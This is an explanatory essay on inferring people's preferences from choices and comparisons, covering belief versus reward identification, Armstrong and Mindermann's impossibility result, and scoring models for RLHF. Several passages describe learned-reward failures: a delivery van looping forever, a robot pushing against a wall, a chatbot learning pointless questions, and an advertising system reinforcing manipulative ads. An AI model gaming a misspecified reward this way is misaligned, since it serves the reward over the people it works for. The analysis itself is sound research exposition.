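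The audit shows that engagement and stated preferences can diverge on a real platform, as the model predicts, but not that present bias is the cause. Someone who replies furiously to a post may not have wanted to see it even while replying, in which case the platform was wrong to treat the reply as a sign that they did. The stated preferences also came from a survey, where people could say they would rather see calmer posts without giving anything up. In a closer parallel to the Amsterdam experiment, people would choose next week's feed and then be allowed to change it when the week arrived.

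## Beliefs about the future and planning errors

A person who buys a durable car acts on what they believe will happen to it, and the dealer's records don't contain that belief. The first buyer in the earlier example gets 20 from driving the durable car. Suppose she is certain that it will run. Another buyer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it will break down and give him nothing, but he would get 25 from driving it if it runs. Both pay 10 for it. With γ = 0.9, the action values are

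certain buyer: −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8

doubtful buyer: −10 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 25 = 8

If the cheap car's action value is 6.8 for both, each of them buys the durable car 77 per cent of the time.

New information would distinguish the two buyers. Suppose the durable car breaks down one time in five, and the dealer gives buyers the reliability figures. The doubtful buyer learns nothing new and chooses as before. The certain buyer's action value falls to −10 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 20 = 4.4, and she buys the durable car only 8 per cent of the time. If the dealer instead offered a free replacement for any car that broke down, the certain buyer would see no benefit, while the doubtful buyer would choose the durable car more than 99 per cent of the time.

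Doubt can also look like impatience, because anticipated value here is the product of γ, the probability and the later reward. If someone is certain that both cars will run, gets 25 from driving the durable one and 15 from driving the cheap one, and has a γ of 0.72, their action values are also 8 and 6.8.

### Assuming that people's beliefs are right

Economists usually assume that people have rational expectations, meaning that their beliefs match the true probabilities. Rust made this assumption in his study of Harold Zurcher's bus engines. Under it, people know how common breakdowns are but may still be surprised by a particular one.

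An observer who made this assumption and found that a fifth of durable cars break down would infer that both buyers get 25 from driving one that runs. That is correct only for the doubtful buyer. The observer would also predict that the dealer's reliability figures will have no effect, since on this assumption everyone already knows them.

Most estimators assume rational expectations because beliefs involve so many unknowns. Rust's model has 90 mileage steps and two actions, so beliefs about next month's mileage consist of 90 × 90 × 2 = 16,200 probabilities. Zurcher's decisions supply only 90 choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong identifying assumption.

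The assumption that a person's beliefs match the observed frequencies was reasonable for Zurcher, who had watched the same buses for years. It is harder to defend for people who buy a car once a decade or rate the behaviour of an AI system they have never used. The assumption can also fail when a person knows more than the observer. A buyer whose mechanic has just checked the engine may be right to feel certain that the car won't break down, even though a fifth of similar cars do. The observer would assume she expects the average risk and so overestimate how much she wants the car.

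### Learning from recorded transitions

Some newer IRL methods, which computer scientists call model-free, never estimate the probabilities of next states. They use recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. One common form adjusts its estimates until the action value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, on average over the records.

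Using actual outcomes in place of people's expectations is useful when the next state is too complicated to predict. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers decide whether to continue partly based on what they expect from later chapters, but it isn't clear how to specify those expectations, since the state includes the text of the chapter. Lee and colleagues instead used the chapters that actually followed. To separate the cost of continuing from the anticipated value, they used quitting as the anchor action and set its reward to zero.

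A method that averages over recorded next states implicitly assumes that the reader has rational expectations. The average describes what happened, so it equals the reader's anticipated value only if the reader's expectations were right on average.

Suppose a chapter costs 1 and ends on a cliffhanger, and readers expect the next state to be worth 5. With γ = 0.9, the action value of buying is −1 + 4.5 = 3.5. The next chapter disappoints them, and their quitting rate shows that the state is worth only 3. A method that uses the recorded transition subtracts 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from 3.5 and infers an immediate reward of 0.8, as if readers enjoyed paying, when the true reward is −1. If readers later learned to distrust cliffhangers, they would buy fewer chapters, which the inferred reward would not predict.

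### Inferring beliefs from tennis serves

An observer who knows the reward can use the same equations in reverse to infer beliefs. Sport suits this approach because the rules define winning. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied how leading professionals choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. They set the reward at 1 for winning the service game, the series of points in which one player serves, and at 0 for losing it. A serve that doesn't end the game has no immediate reward, so its action value is entirely anticipated value, which is the probability the server assigns to winning the game.

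The data came from the Match Charting Project, an online database in which volunteers record professional matches play by play. The main analysis covers hard-court matches from ten pairings among six players, all of whom had been ranked first in the world. It includes, for example, 523 service games by Roger Federer against Rafael Nadal and 135 by Andre Agassi against Pete Sampras.

To choose a direction, a server needs to know how likely the serve is to land in and how likely he is to win the rally if it does. Both probabilities can depend on the score and on the directions of the last two first serves, which Anderson and colleagues call muscle memory. With two probabilities for each of three directions in 298 situations, there are 1,788 probabilities to identify. The server's choices provide only 596 independent frequencies, so knowing the reward isn't enough to identify his beliefs.

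The researchers therefore restricted the probabilities. In their preferred version, the probabilities depend on the serve's direction, the side of the court, whether it is a first or second serve, and whether it repeats the direction of the previous first serve to the same side. They estimated the remaining 32 numbers from the outcomes of the serves. They also assumed that the probabilities stay the same over the years, and their test did not reject this assumption for any of the ten pairings.

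They then fitted three models of how far ahead the server plans. In the first, he maximises his chance of winning on the current serve. In the second, he maximises his chance of winning the point, taking into account that he has a second serve if he misses the first. In the third, he maximises his chance of winning the whole game. For each model, they estimated the beliefs that best explained the observed serves and compared them with the probabilities estimated from the outcomes.

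The data usually ruled out the first model because players serve differently when they have a second chance. Federer, for example, aimed 9 per cent of his first serves at Novak Djokovic's body but 34 per cent of his second serves. The whole-game model also nearly always failed, because it could explain the serves only if players were too pessimistic about their chances. The model in which players plan one point ahead usually fitted best, and their serves were close to the best choice given the beliefs that model implied. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players' mistakes come mainly from wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, and much less from an inability to plan.

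The mistakes appear to reduce servers' chances of winning considerably. Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic would rise from 71 to 91.5 per cent if he chose the best directions and Djokovic did not adapt. Small gains on each point add up over a game. Raising a server's share of points won from 50 to 55 per cent raises his share of service games won from 50 to about 62 per cent.

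Earlier studies found that professionals win about equally often whichever way they serve, and one of these studies covered nearly 500,000 serves. Game theory predicts this for players who mix directions in equilibrium, since a server would otherwise do better to favour the more successful direction. Anderson and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the directions are equally likely to win the point in nine of their ten pairings, but in only two when they leave out muscle memory. Their case therefore depends on differences between situations, which can be detected from each pairing's few hundred games only with a restrictive model. Choosing the best direction from noisy estimates also exaggerates the possible gain. They checked for this by drawing many other sets of probabilities compatible with the data, and the improved strategies still won significantly more often.

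Even with a known reward, the inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the observer assumes the server plans. The same serves imply that players are more pessimistic under the whole-game model than under the one-point model. The assumed reward could also be slightly wrong, since a player who hides his favourite serve until late in the match is willing to lose some service games to win the match.

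### Asking people what they expect

Few decisions have a reward as clear as winning at tennis, so another approach is to measure beliefs directly. Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that economists should ask people for probabilities instead of assuming what they believe, because many combinations of preferences and expectations can explain the same choices. Surveys have increasingly done this since the early 1990s. Researchers can use the answers to check or replace assumptions such as rational expectations.

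For the two car buyers, the observer would only need to ask how likely the durable car is to run. If she says 100 per cent and he says 80 per cent, the observer can infer from the same action value of 8 that driving it is worth 20 to her and 25 to him.

In a 2008 study of contraception, Adeline Delavande combined women's stated expectations with their actual choices. She asked women which method they used and how likely they thought outcomes such as pregnancy and sexually transmitted disease were under different methods. A woman who doesn't use the pill may care little about its effectiveness, or she may doubt that it works. The stated probabilities let Delavande separate these explanations and estimate how much weight women gave each outcome. Effectiveness, protection against disease and a partner's disapproval mattered most. The weight on avoiding pregnancy still covers years of consequences,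 so it doesn't show how much of the value is immediate.

Measurements of beliefs also show how much they differ between people. Dominitz and Manski (2005), in *Measuring and Interpreting Expectations of Equity Returns*, analysed what Americans expected from the stock market in two surveys between 1999 and 2004. Their findings suggest that people differ in how they form expectations, but that each person's method is stable. If so, an observer who assumes everyone has the same beliefs will mistake some of these differences for differences in preferences. For example, someone who holds no shares because they expect poor returns might seem unusually afraid of risk.

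However, the answers have to be accurate. Manski's later review, *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, also covers researchers' doubts about whether people have well-defined probabilities in mind. Someone who answers "50 per cent" may simply not know. If the doubtful car buyer says 80 per cent but acts as if the chance were 90, the observer will infer that driving is worth 25 to him when it is worth only 22.2.

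### When the person plans badly

Someone with accurate beliefs can still be bad at pursuing what they want. They may forget a step, give in to temptation or fail to think far enough ahead. An observer who allows for such errors has to infer both the reward and the way the person pursues it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including the person's foresight, biases and mistakes. They prove that even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and what would happen as a result, can't rule out any reward function.

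Any reward can be paired with a planner that produces the person's actual behaviour whatever the reward is, and the pair will predict every choice correctly. A planner can prescribe any behaviour in any environment, so records from different environments don't reduce this ambiguity. That makes it much worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping.

An assistant that has to act on the person's behalf therefore has no safe choice. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the assistant does, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best possible behaviour by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Since every reward fits the person's behaviour, the assistant can't rule that reward out.

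### Why simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores the reward seems contrived. When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. An observer might similarly look for the simplest combination of planner and reward that fits the observed choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the person's behaviour also describes that behaviour, since applying the planner to the reward produces it. The program for a fitting pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. But they construct three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, whose programs are hardly any longer than that.

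| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

Each pair needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions, so all three are among the simplest that fit the behaviour. For someone who always orders salad, the first pair describes a person who wants nothing and orders salad out of habit. The second describes a person who loves ordering salad and never thinks ahead. This pair treats all anticipated value as immediate reward, as the logarithm of the choice probability does in the earlier section. The third describes a person who hates ordering salad and always does what they hate most.

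Choosing the simplest explanation also can't distinguish the true reward from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the true reward and add an instruction for the planner to reverse it back, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. The salad eater could therefore want to be healthy and plan sensibly, or want to be ill and consistently work against that wish.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the degenerate pairs. They can't prove it, because nobody has formally defined a sensible account. They argue that such an account has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and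 some change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a sensible account needs information that isn't in the behaviour. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the degenerate pairs remain about as simple as any other pair, so a preference for simplicity wouldn't reliably select the right one.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language that describes the true planner and reward with a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their result to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, take little code. Choosing a language that favours the true pair would also require already knowing that pair. They considered penalising programs that take long to run, but found that versions of the degenerate pairs still do well. Requiring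 only the reward or only the planner to be simple doesn't help either, because a reward of zero everywhere is as simple as possible and always taking the highest immediate reward is a very simple planner.

### Which assumptions make inference possible

People's everyday judgements about what others want often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that an AI system also needs some of these "normative assumptions", because it cannot learn them from observation, however much it has.

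In one example, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Only four tens can beat Alice's hand, and Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, matching his bet so that the better hand wins. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both explain the call. An observer who could inspect Alice's reasoning might find a calculation about the cards or one about Bob's manner, but would still have to assume which process in her brain represents which thing in the world.

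Assumptions about planning also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advertising system shows someone a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product. If the system assumes people always choose well, it will conclude that they wanted the product and show more such advertisements. If it allows that the advertisement may have made them choose badly, it can treat the purchase as something they didn't want.

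The softmax rule is itself a normative assumption. It makes better actions more likely than worse ones, which excludes a planner that always does the opposite of what the person wants. But it treats mistakes as random, so it leads to wrong conclusions about what people want when they make the same mistake every time. Someone who smokes every day but wishes they could stop would seem to want to smoke.

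*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies separate yes-or-no decisions in which a person can make two kinds of mistake. A doctor, for example, can treat a healthy patient or fail to treat a sick one. Suppose she treats everyone whose chance of being ill is above 20 per cent. At that threshold the two risks are equally bad to her, so she must consider missing an illness four times as bad as treating someone needlessly. If every patient were obviously sick or obviously healthy, an observer couldn't infer this ratio from her decisions. The study proves that more uncertain decisions make such preferences easier to infer, and that an observer can then identify them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

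This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because if a doctor's errors had no pattern or limit, her choices would be consistent with any preferences. It also doesn't separate immediate reward from anticipated value, because the doctor's ratio reflects how bad she considers a missed illness overall, including everything she expects to follow from it.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled sequences of decisions. They assumed that people follow the softmax rule but may hold false beliefs and may be present-biased, with or without foreseeing that bias. Their program starts with many equally likely combinations of preferences, beliefs, degrees of bias and noise, then calculates the probability of each given the path a person takes. Each place to eat gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut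 can be immediately tempting but worth less overall than a vegetarian meal.

In the main example, Alice is taking the shortest route to a vegetarian café when she reaches a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had simply wanted a doughnut and known about the shop's other branch, which was closer to where she started, she would have gone there. The program infers that her behaviour is either very random or naively present-biased. If she is present-biased, she must prefer the café overall, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, perhaps because she foresaw the temptation. If her route passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known that it was closed.

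In one example, a person goes to a doughnut shop twice and to a café once, by the long route. A program that ignores present bias infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' program gives a 59 per cent probability that the person prefers the café, because the detour suggests an effort to avoid temptation.

The researchers compared the program's conclusions with human judgements. When 120 people knew that the person in the example had accurate information and had gone to the café before, they rated temptation as the best explanation for both Alice's and Beth's paths. Another 71 people saw one of the two paths without this background and wrote their own explanations, which mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program also ranked temptation lower. Of 50 people who saw the three visits, 54 per cent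 thought the person preferred the café.

That last figure has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split. The walkers were also invented, so there were no real preferences to compare the answers with. Agreement between the program and human judges suggests that they share some assumptions about how people plan, but those assumptions could be wrong. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such programs and for tests in more realistic settings.

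## What people judge when they compare or rate AI behaviour

Companies that train AI systems more often ask people to compare two things a system has done than watch them make choices in their own lives. People might compare two short clips of a robot moving or two answers from a chatbot. Someone may prefer the clip in which the robot walks to the door because they like how it walks, or because they expect it to go through the door next. The preference is the same in both cases, so a developer who learns from it, like the observer at the car dealer's, can't tell the reason from the choice alone.

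### From comparisons to a reward model

Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, people compare many pairs of clips. A program then fits a reward model, typically a neural network that assigns a reward to every step, so that the clips people preferred get higher scores. Finally, the developer trains the AI system to earn as much of this reward as possible.

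Fitting the reward model requires a rule that links scores to preferences. Most researchers use the softmax choice rule, which for two clips becomes

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of clip 2 − score of clip 1))

The program adjusts the rewards to make the preferences people gave as probable as possible. The result depends on how the score is defined. Under the standard definition, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, the score is the sum of the rewards inside the clip, so it leaves out everything the person expects to happen after the clip ends.

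*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, gives an example in which people don't seem to judge clips by the sum of their rewards. One clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

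According to *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), the rewards fitted in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments expressed anticipated reward, even though the fitting assumed that people ignored the future. This is only weak evidence about what people judge, because a network that learns from whole clips may also give credit to steps just because they tend to come before a reward.

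### Three ways to score a clip

Suppose a clip starts in state s₀, contains T actions, and ends in state s_T. Researchers have proposed three main scores for it.

| Score | Formula | What the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s,a) | The reward inside the clip |
| Negative regret | Σ [Q(s,a) − V(s)] | How far the actions fall short of the best ones |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s,a) + V(s_T) | The reward inside the clip and what they expect after it |

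The sums run over the steps in the clip. Knox and colleagues proposed regret, which is the negative of the summed advantages. A person who judges by regret prefers the clip with less of it. Their Q and V assume the best possible behaviour, so V(s) is the highest Q in the state and the best action has zero regret. Marklund and Van Roy proposed the bootstrapped return. In their model, V is whatever the person expects, whether or not they are right. Both teams mostly leave out discounting, so γ is 1 below unless stated otherwise.

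Regret and bootstrapped return are closely related. If every action has a certain outcome, the values of the states in the middle of a clip cancel, which leaves

regret = V(s₀) − [Σ r(s,a) + V(s_T)]

For two clips that start in the same state, a person with a given V will therefore have the same preference under either score. The scores can imply different preferences when the clips start in different states or when the outcome depends on luck. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the bootstrapped return is high because the outcome is good, but the regret is also high because buying the ticket was a poor decision.

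### A treasure and a grid that may wrap around

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the role of beliefs with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Each step gives a reward of −1. Clip A shows one step to the left, away from the treasure, and clip B shows two steps towards it. The partial return is −1 for A and −2 for B, so someone who judged only the reward inside the clips would tend to prefer A.

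To see what the other scores imply, suppose the grid is a row of six cells. The robot starts in the second cell, and the treasure, worth 10, is in the sixth. After clip B, the robot is two steps from the treasure, so V is 8 and the bootstrapped return is −2 + 8 = 6. After clip A, it is five steps away, so V is 5 and the bootstrapped return is −1 + 5 = 4. With these returns, the person prefers B about 88 per cent of the time.

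Another person wants the same treasure but believes the grid wraps around, so a robot that leaves on the left reappears on the right. This person thinks the robot is one step from the treasure after clip A. For them, the bootstrapped return of A is −1 + 9 = 8 and that of B is still 6, so they prefer A 88 per cent of the time.

Regret predicts the same preferences, but a learner that assumes regret can infer the wrong reward from them. Suppose the grid does not wrap around and the learner has a correct map of it. If the learner assumes that the second person also has a correct map, it can explain the preference for A only by inferring a reward somewhere to the left. A robot trained on that reward would keep pushing against the left-hand wall. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the preference to an error in the person's V, keep the reward for the treasure, and plan a route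 with its own map.

The same difficulty arises in chess, where people usually prefer a clip in which their side captures the opponent's queen, but only because they expect the capture to help them win. A learner that mistakes this anticipated value for reward may go after queens even when doing so loses the game.

### When goals can be separated from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy prove from two axioms that preferences between clips can reveal the reward even when the person's beliefs are wrong.

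The first is that some reward function describes what the person wants from whole, endless futures. Given two uncertain futures, the person prefers the one with the higher expected total reward, with the discount factor γ set as close to 1 as necessary.

Under the second axiom, the person has a fixed idea of how events would continue from each state. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the first clip followed by its imagined continuation to the second followed by its own. The imagined future may be unrealistic, but where it starts must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. A person who thinks a robot will never work again after falling down the stairs, but would otherwise work forever, violates this condition.

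If both axioms hold, some combination of r and V reproduces all the person's preferences between clips. In every such combination, r also ranks whole futures as the person does. The learner can therefore fit both functions, discard V, and use r with better beliefs about the world. The learner can multiply r by a positive number or add the same constant to every step without changing the ranking of endless futures, but r is otherwise unique.

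Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who want a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One knows that the robot can't pass through walls. The other believes that the grid wraps around, and so places a high value on every corner. Both compared random clips of length 3 according to the bootstrapped return and the softmax rule. The learner recovered the same reward from both people, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons, or 600 per cell, to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range between the lowest and highest rewards.

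For this test, the researchers had removed all pairs of clips that ended in the same state, which made the task harder. When two clips end in the same state, V(s_T) cancels and the preference depends only on the rewards inside the clips. Learning was faster when the researchers included such pairs, especially when they multiplied the simulated person's V by 2, 4 or 8 so that anticipated value dominated the other comparisons. The simulated people followed the assumed rule exactly, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with real people.

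Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the learner assumes the wrong score. The table shows whether a learner that knows how the environment works and has unlimited comparisons ends up with a reward that serves the person's goals.

| What people actually judge | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
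| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return does well in the first row because it includes partial return as the special case where V is zero. A simple example reproduces the failure in the lower left corner. Suppose two actions in the same state have rewards of 0 and 0.5. In the clips people see, the first action usually leads to a state worth 1 and the second to a state worth −1. People prefer the first clip because its reward plus end-state value is 1, compared with −0.5 for the second. A learner that assumes partial return wrongly concludes that the first action has the higher reward, even if people's beliefs about the end states are correct.

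### Why clips can reveal more than choices

This theorem is consistent with the earlier proof that choices leave the state values completely open, because people who compare clips can answer questions that nobody faces when choosing an action.

The earlier ambiguity came from potential shaping, which changes the reward by Φ(s') − Φ(s) when γ is 1 and lowers the state value by Φ(s). If we make both changes, the bootstrapped return of a clip becomes

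Σ r(s,a) + Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) + V(s_T) − Φ(s_T) = Σ r(s,a) + V(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Only the starting state still matters. The comparison can distinguish the two rewards if the clips start in different states, but not if they start in the same state, because Φ(s₀) then cancels.

The two car buyers, one who wants to drive and one who only enjoys buying, make the same purchases because both start at the dealer's. Their preferences differ if we show them a clip of someone driving the durable car and a clip of someone driving the cheap one, with nothing of value afterwards. The buyer who wants to drive scores these clips at 20 and 12 and will almost always prefer the durable car, while the buyer who only enjoys buying scores both at 0 and is indifferent.

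Comparing clips of different lengths also helps. A two-step clip and its own second step end in the same state and share that second step, so their scores differ by exactly the reward for the first step. Under the softmax rule, how often people prefer each clip shows the size of that reward. Marklund and Van Roy's general proof makes weaker assumptions about how noisy the preferences are, but it needs much longer clips, some of which could never happen, such as one that repeats the same action from the same state many times and then jumps to a chosen end state.

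All this depends on people rating a clip higher for starting in a good state, which people who judge by regret don't do. Owners in the car example can only drive, so driving has zero regret for both buyers, and neither buyer prefers one driving clip to the other. In general, shaping leaves every advantage unchanged when the learner knows the environment, so no number of comparisons based on regret can separate immediate reward from anticipated value.

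### What people judged in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants first learned a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick, while a coin adds $1 and a roadblock takes $1 away. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most three moves long. Because the participants had been taught the rewards, the researchers could calculate every score and check which one best explained the preferences.

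The study used data from only 50 of its 143 participants. It excluded 58 for poor answers to questions about the game and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. The remaining participants gave 1,812 preferences. The findings therefore apply to people who understood the rules and paid attention, and people who rate AI systems for a living may not all do so.

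The participants took account of where a clip started and ended. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. The next table shows how well each score predicted preferences that the researchers left out of the fitting. The loss is the average of −log P for the preferences people gave, so lower is better. The last column converts the loss into a typical probability assigned to the actual preference.

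| Score | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts individual preferences better than partial return does, but neither predicts them well, partly because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two scores disagree. The model in the last row has separate weights for the value of the starting state, the reward inside the clip, and the value of the final state. Partial return corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0; bootstrapped return to 0, 1 and 1; and regret to −1, 1 and 1. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1.0 and 0.94.

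The participants therefore counted the future almost as much as the reward inside the clip, and compared the result with the starting state about half as much as regret requires. That puts them midway between regret and bootstrapped return. It also creates a difficulty for Marklund and Van Roy's method. With weights of −w, 1 and 1, the score of a clip is

Σ r(s,a) + V(s_T) − w V(s₀)

Someone who judges by bootstrapped return would give the same scores if their reward were r(s,a) + w[V(s') − V(s)] and they valued states at (1 − w)V. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return will infer that reward and those state values. With w near 0.5, the inferred reward would include about half the change in state value on each step.

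Marklund and Van Roy mention that they could extend their model with a separate quantity for the starting state, which would cover this case. But in a game like this one, where each action always has the same outcome, the extra quantity can absorb the Φ(s₀) that exposed shaping. Real clips would then leave the same ambiguity as choices. A researcher could avoid this by finding w independently, as Knox and colleagues did by teaching people the reward. But people who judge a chatbot or a household robot have their own rewards.

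The game also can't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes. It involves no luck, so regret equals the loss in expected total reward from the start of the clip to its end, and a bad decision always has a bad result.

### Which behaviour the comparisons determine

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify the reward, though in a weaker sense than Marklund and Van Roy use. They count a reward as identified if it leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. A clip has zero regret, the lowest possible, exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the clips that no other clip beats show which actions are best in each state. Knowing these actions is enough to copy the best behaviour in that environment, but it doesn't divide an action's value into immediate reward and anticipated value.

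They show that partial return can fail even this weaker test. Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a risky one gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. A person who always prefers the clip with the higher partial return will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing. The ranking is the same whether the prize is 9, so that the gamble loses 0.5 on average, or 11, so that it gains 0.5. Noisy preferences avoid this particular problem because how often a person prefers one clip to another shows how much their partial returns differ.

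Tasks of varying length cause another failure, with or without noise. Adding 2 to the reward for every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged. But if the reward for each step was originally −1, it is now +1, and a robot trained on this reward will delay reaching its goal for as long as it can.

This mattered in the delivery game, where the clips in each pair from the first round of data had the same number of moves before the game ended. With a reward fitted by assuming partial return, the van did worse than one moving at random, while a reward fitted by assuming regret produced near-optimal driving. The researchers then collected a second round of comparisons, including clips that ended early, to improve the results for partial return. With data from both rounds, both methods always produced near-optimal driving from about 180 preferences or more, but regret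 succeeded more often with between 18 and 90.

Knox and colleagues also simulated 100 random versions of the game, in which each method learned from preferences that followed its own assumption. The regret method produced near-optimal behaviour in 83 versions after 30 comparisons and in 96 after 3,000. The partial return method did so in 73 and 91.

### Mistaking the advantage for reward

Training that assumes people judge by partial return often works, even though people may judge by something close to regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that this is because the reward model learns the advantage of each action. Training fits a number to each step so that the totals explain the preferences. If people judge by regret, these numbers are advantages, even if the developer calls them rewards.

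Training an AI system on the exact advantages is harmless in the environment where people gave the preferences. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the highest total the system can earn from any state is 0. Because anticipated value is 0 everywhere, the discount factor no longer matters, and the system does best by taking the action with the highest advantage, which is also the best action under the true reward. This is potential shaping with Φ equal to V.

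The usual training wastes computation in this case because it plans ahead using numbers that already include anticipated value. The system could instead pick the action with the highest advantage in each state. Like the log choice probability in the earlier section, the learned reward fits behaviour in the original environment but does not show what the person enjoys.

Errors in the learned advantages can do more damage. Knox and colleagues show that treating these advantages as reward changes the best behaviour only if the highest learned advantage differs from 0 in at least one state. The effect then depends on loops, which are paths that return to their starting state.

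Suppose the van steps away from its destination and then comes back. The first step has an advantage of −2, because it wastes two moves, and the second has an advantage of 0. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't reveal a constant added to every step, so the learned values might all be too high by 3. The loop then totals 1 + 3 = 4 instead of −2, and a van trained to maximise its total will repeat the loop forever. A van that picks the highest value in each state still drives straight to the destination, because the constant doesn't change which action is highest. Clips that end early can prevent the problem by determining the constant, provided that people agree that nothing of value happens after the end.

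### Comparing a chatbot's answers

It is particularly hard to tell what people judge when they compare a language model's answers. In a typical comparison, the state is the conversation so far and each answer is a single action. Both answers start from the same state and are one step long, so comparing them can't separate immediate reward from anticipated value.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a program. An immediate answer is worth 3 to them. A clarifying question is a nuisance worth −1, but it leads to an answer worth 6, for a total of 5. A rater who judges only the immediate reply prefers the answer (3 against −1), while one who considers what comes next prefers the question (5 against 3). A developer who sees a preference for the question can't tell whether the rater expects a better program or just likes chatbots that ask questions.

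Developers usually treat the fitted score as the reward for an answer and train the model to give the highest-scoring answer as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Knox and colleagues call this an odd assumption for a chatbot that holds long conversations. Choosing the highest-scoring answer makes more sense if the score is an advantage or an action value, since both already include what the rater expects to follow. The two differ only by V(s), which is the same for every answer to a given conversation, so they rank the answers the same way.

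The difference matters once a developer adds up scores over several turns. Suppose a chatbot can answer immediately, for a reward of 3, or first ask a pointless question, for a reward of −1, and then give the same answer. The action values are 2 for the question and 3 for the immediate answer. If the developer treats these as rewards, asking first earns 2 + 3 = 5 and answering immediately earns 3, so the chatbot learns to ask pointless questions. The total of 5 counts the eventual answer twice. The advantages are −1 for the question and 0 for the immediate answer, so a chatbot trained on them answers immediately. Comparisons between replies to the same message can't show whether the reward model has learned action values or advantages, because the gap is 1 in both.

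Some algorithms avoid this step by learning behaviour directly. One, which Joey Hejna and colleagues derived from the regret account in 2023, fits the system's behaviour to the preferences without first estimating a reward. The developer then has no reward to misinterpret, but also no separate estimate of what people want.

### Changing how people judge

Researchers can also ask people to judge in a particular way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with clips from the delivery game. They aimed to change how people turned their wants into a preference, without changing the wants themselves.

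In the first experiment, the researchers showed participants the calculated partial return or regret of each clip. In the second, they trained participants to judge by one of these scores. Both methods brought preferences close to the intended score, but the first is useful only as a demonstration, since a developer who could calculate the scores would already know the reward. In the third experiment, changing only the wording of the question moved preferences in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some scores in some settings.

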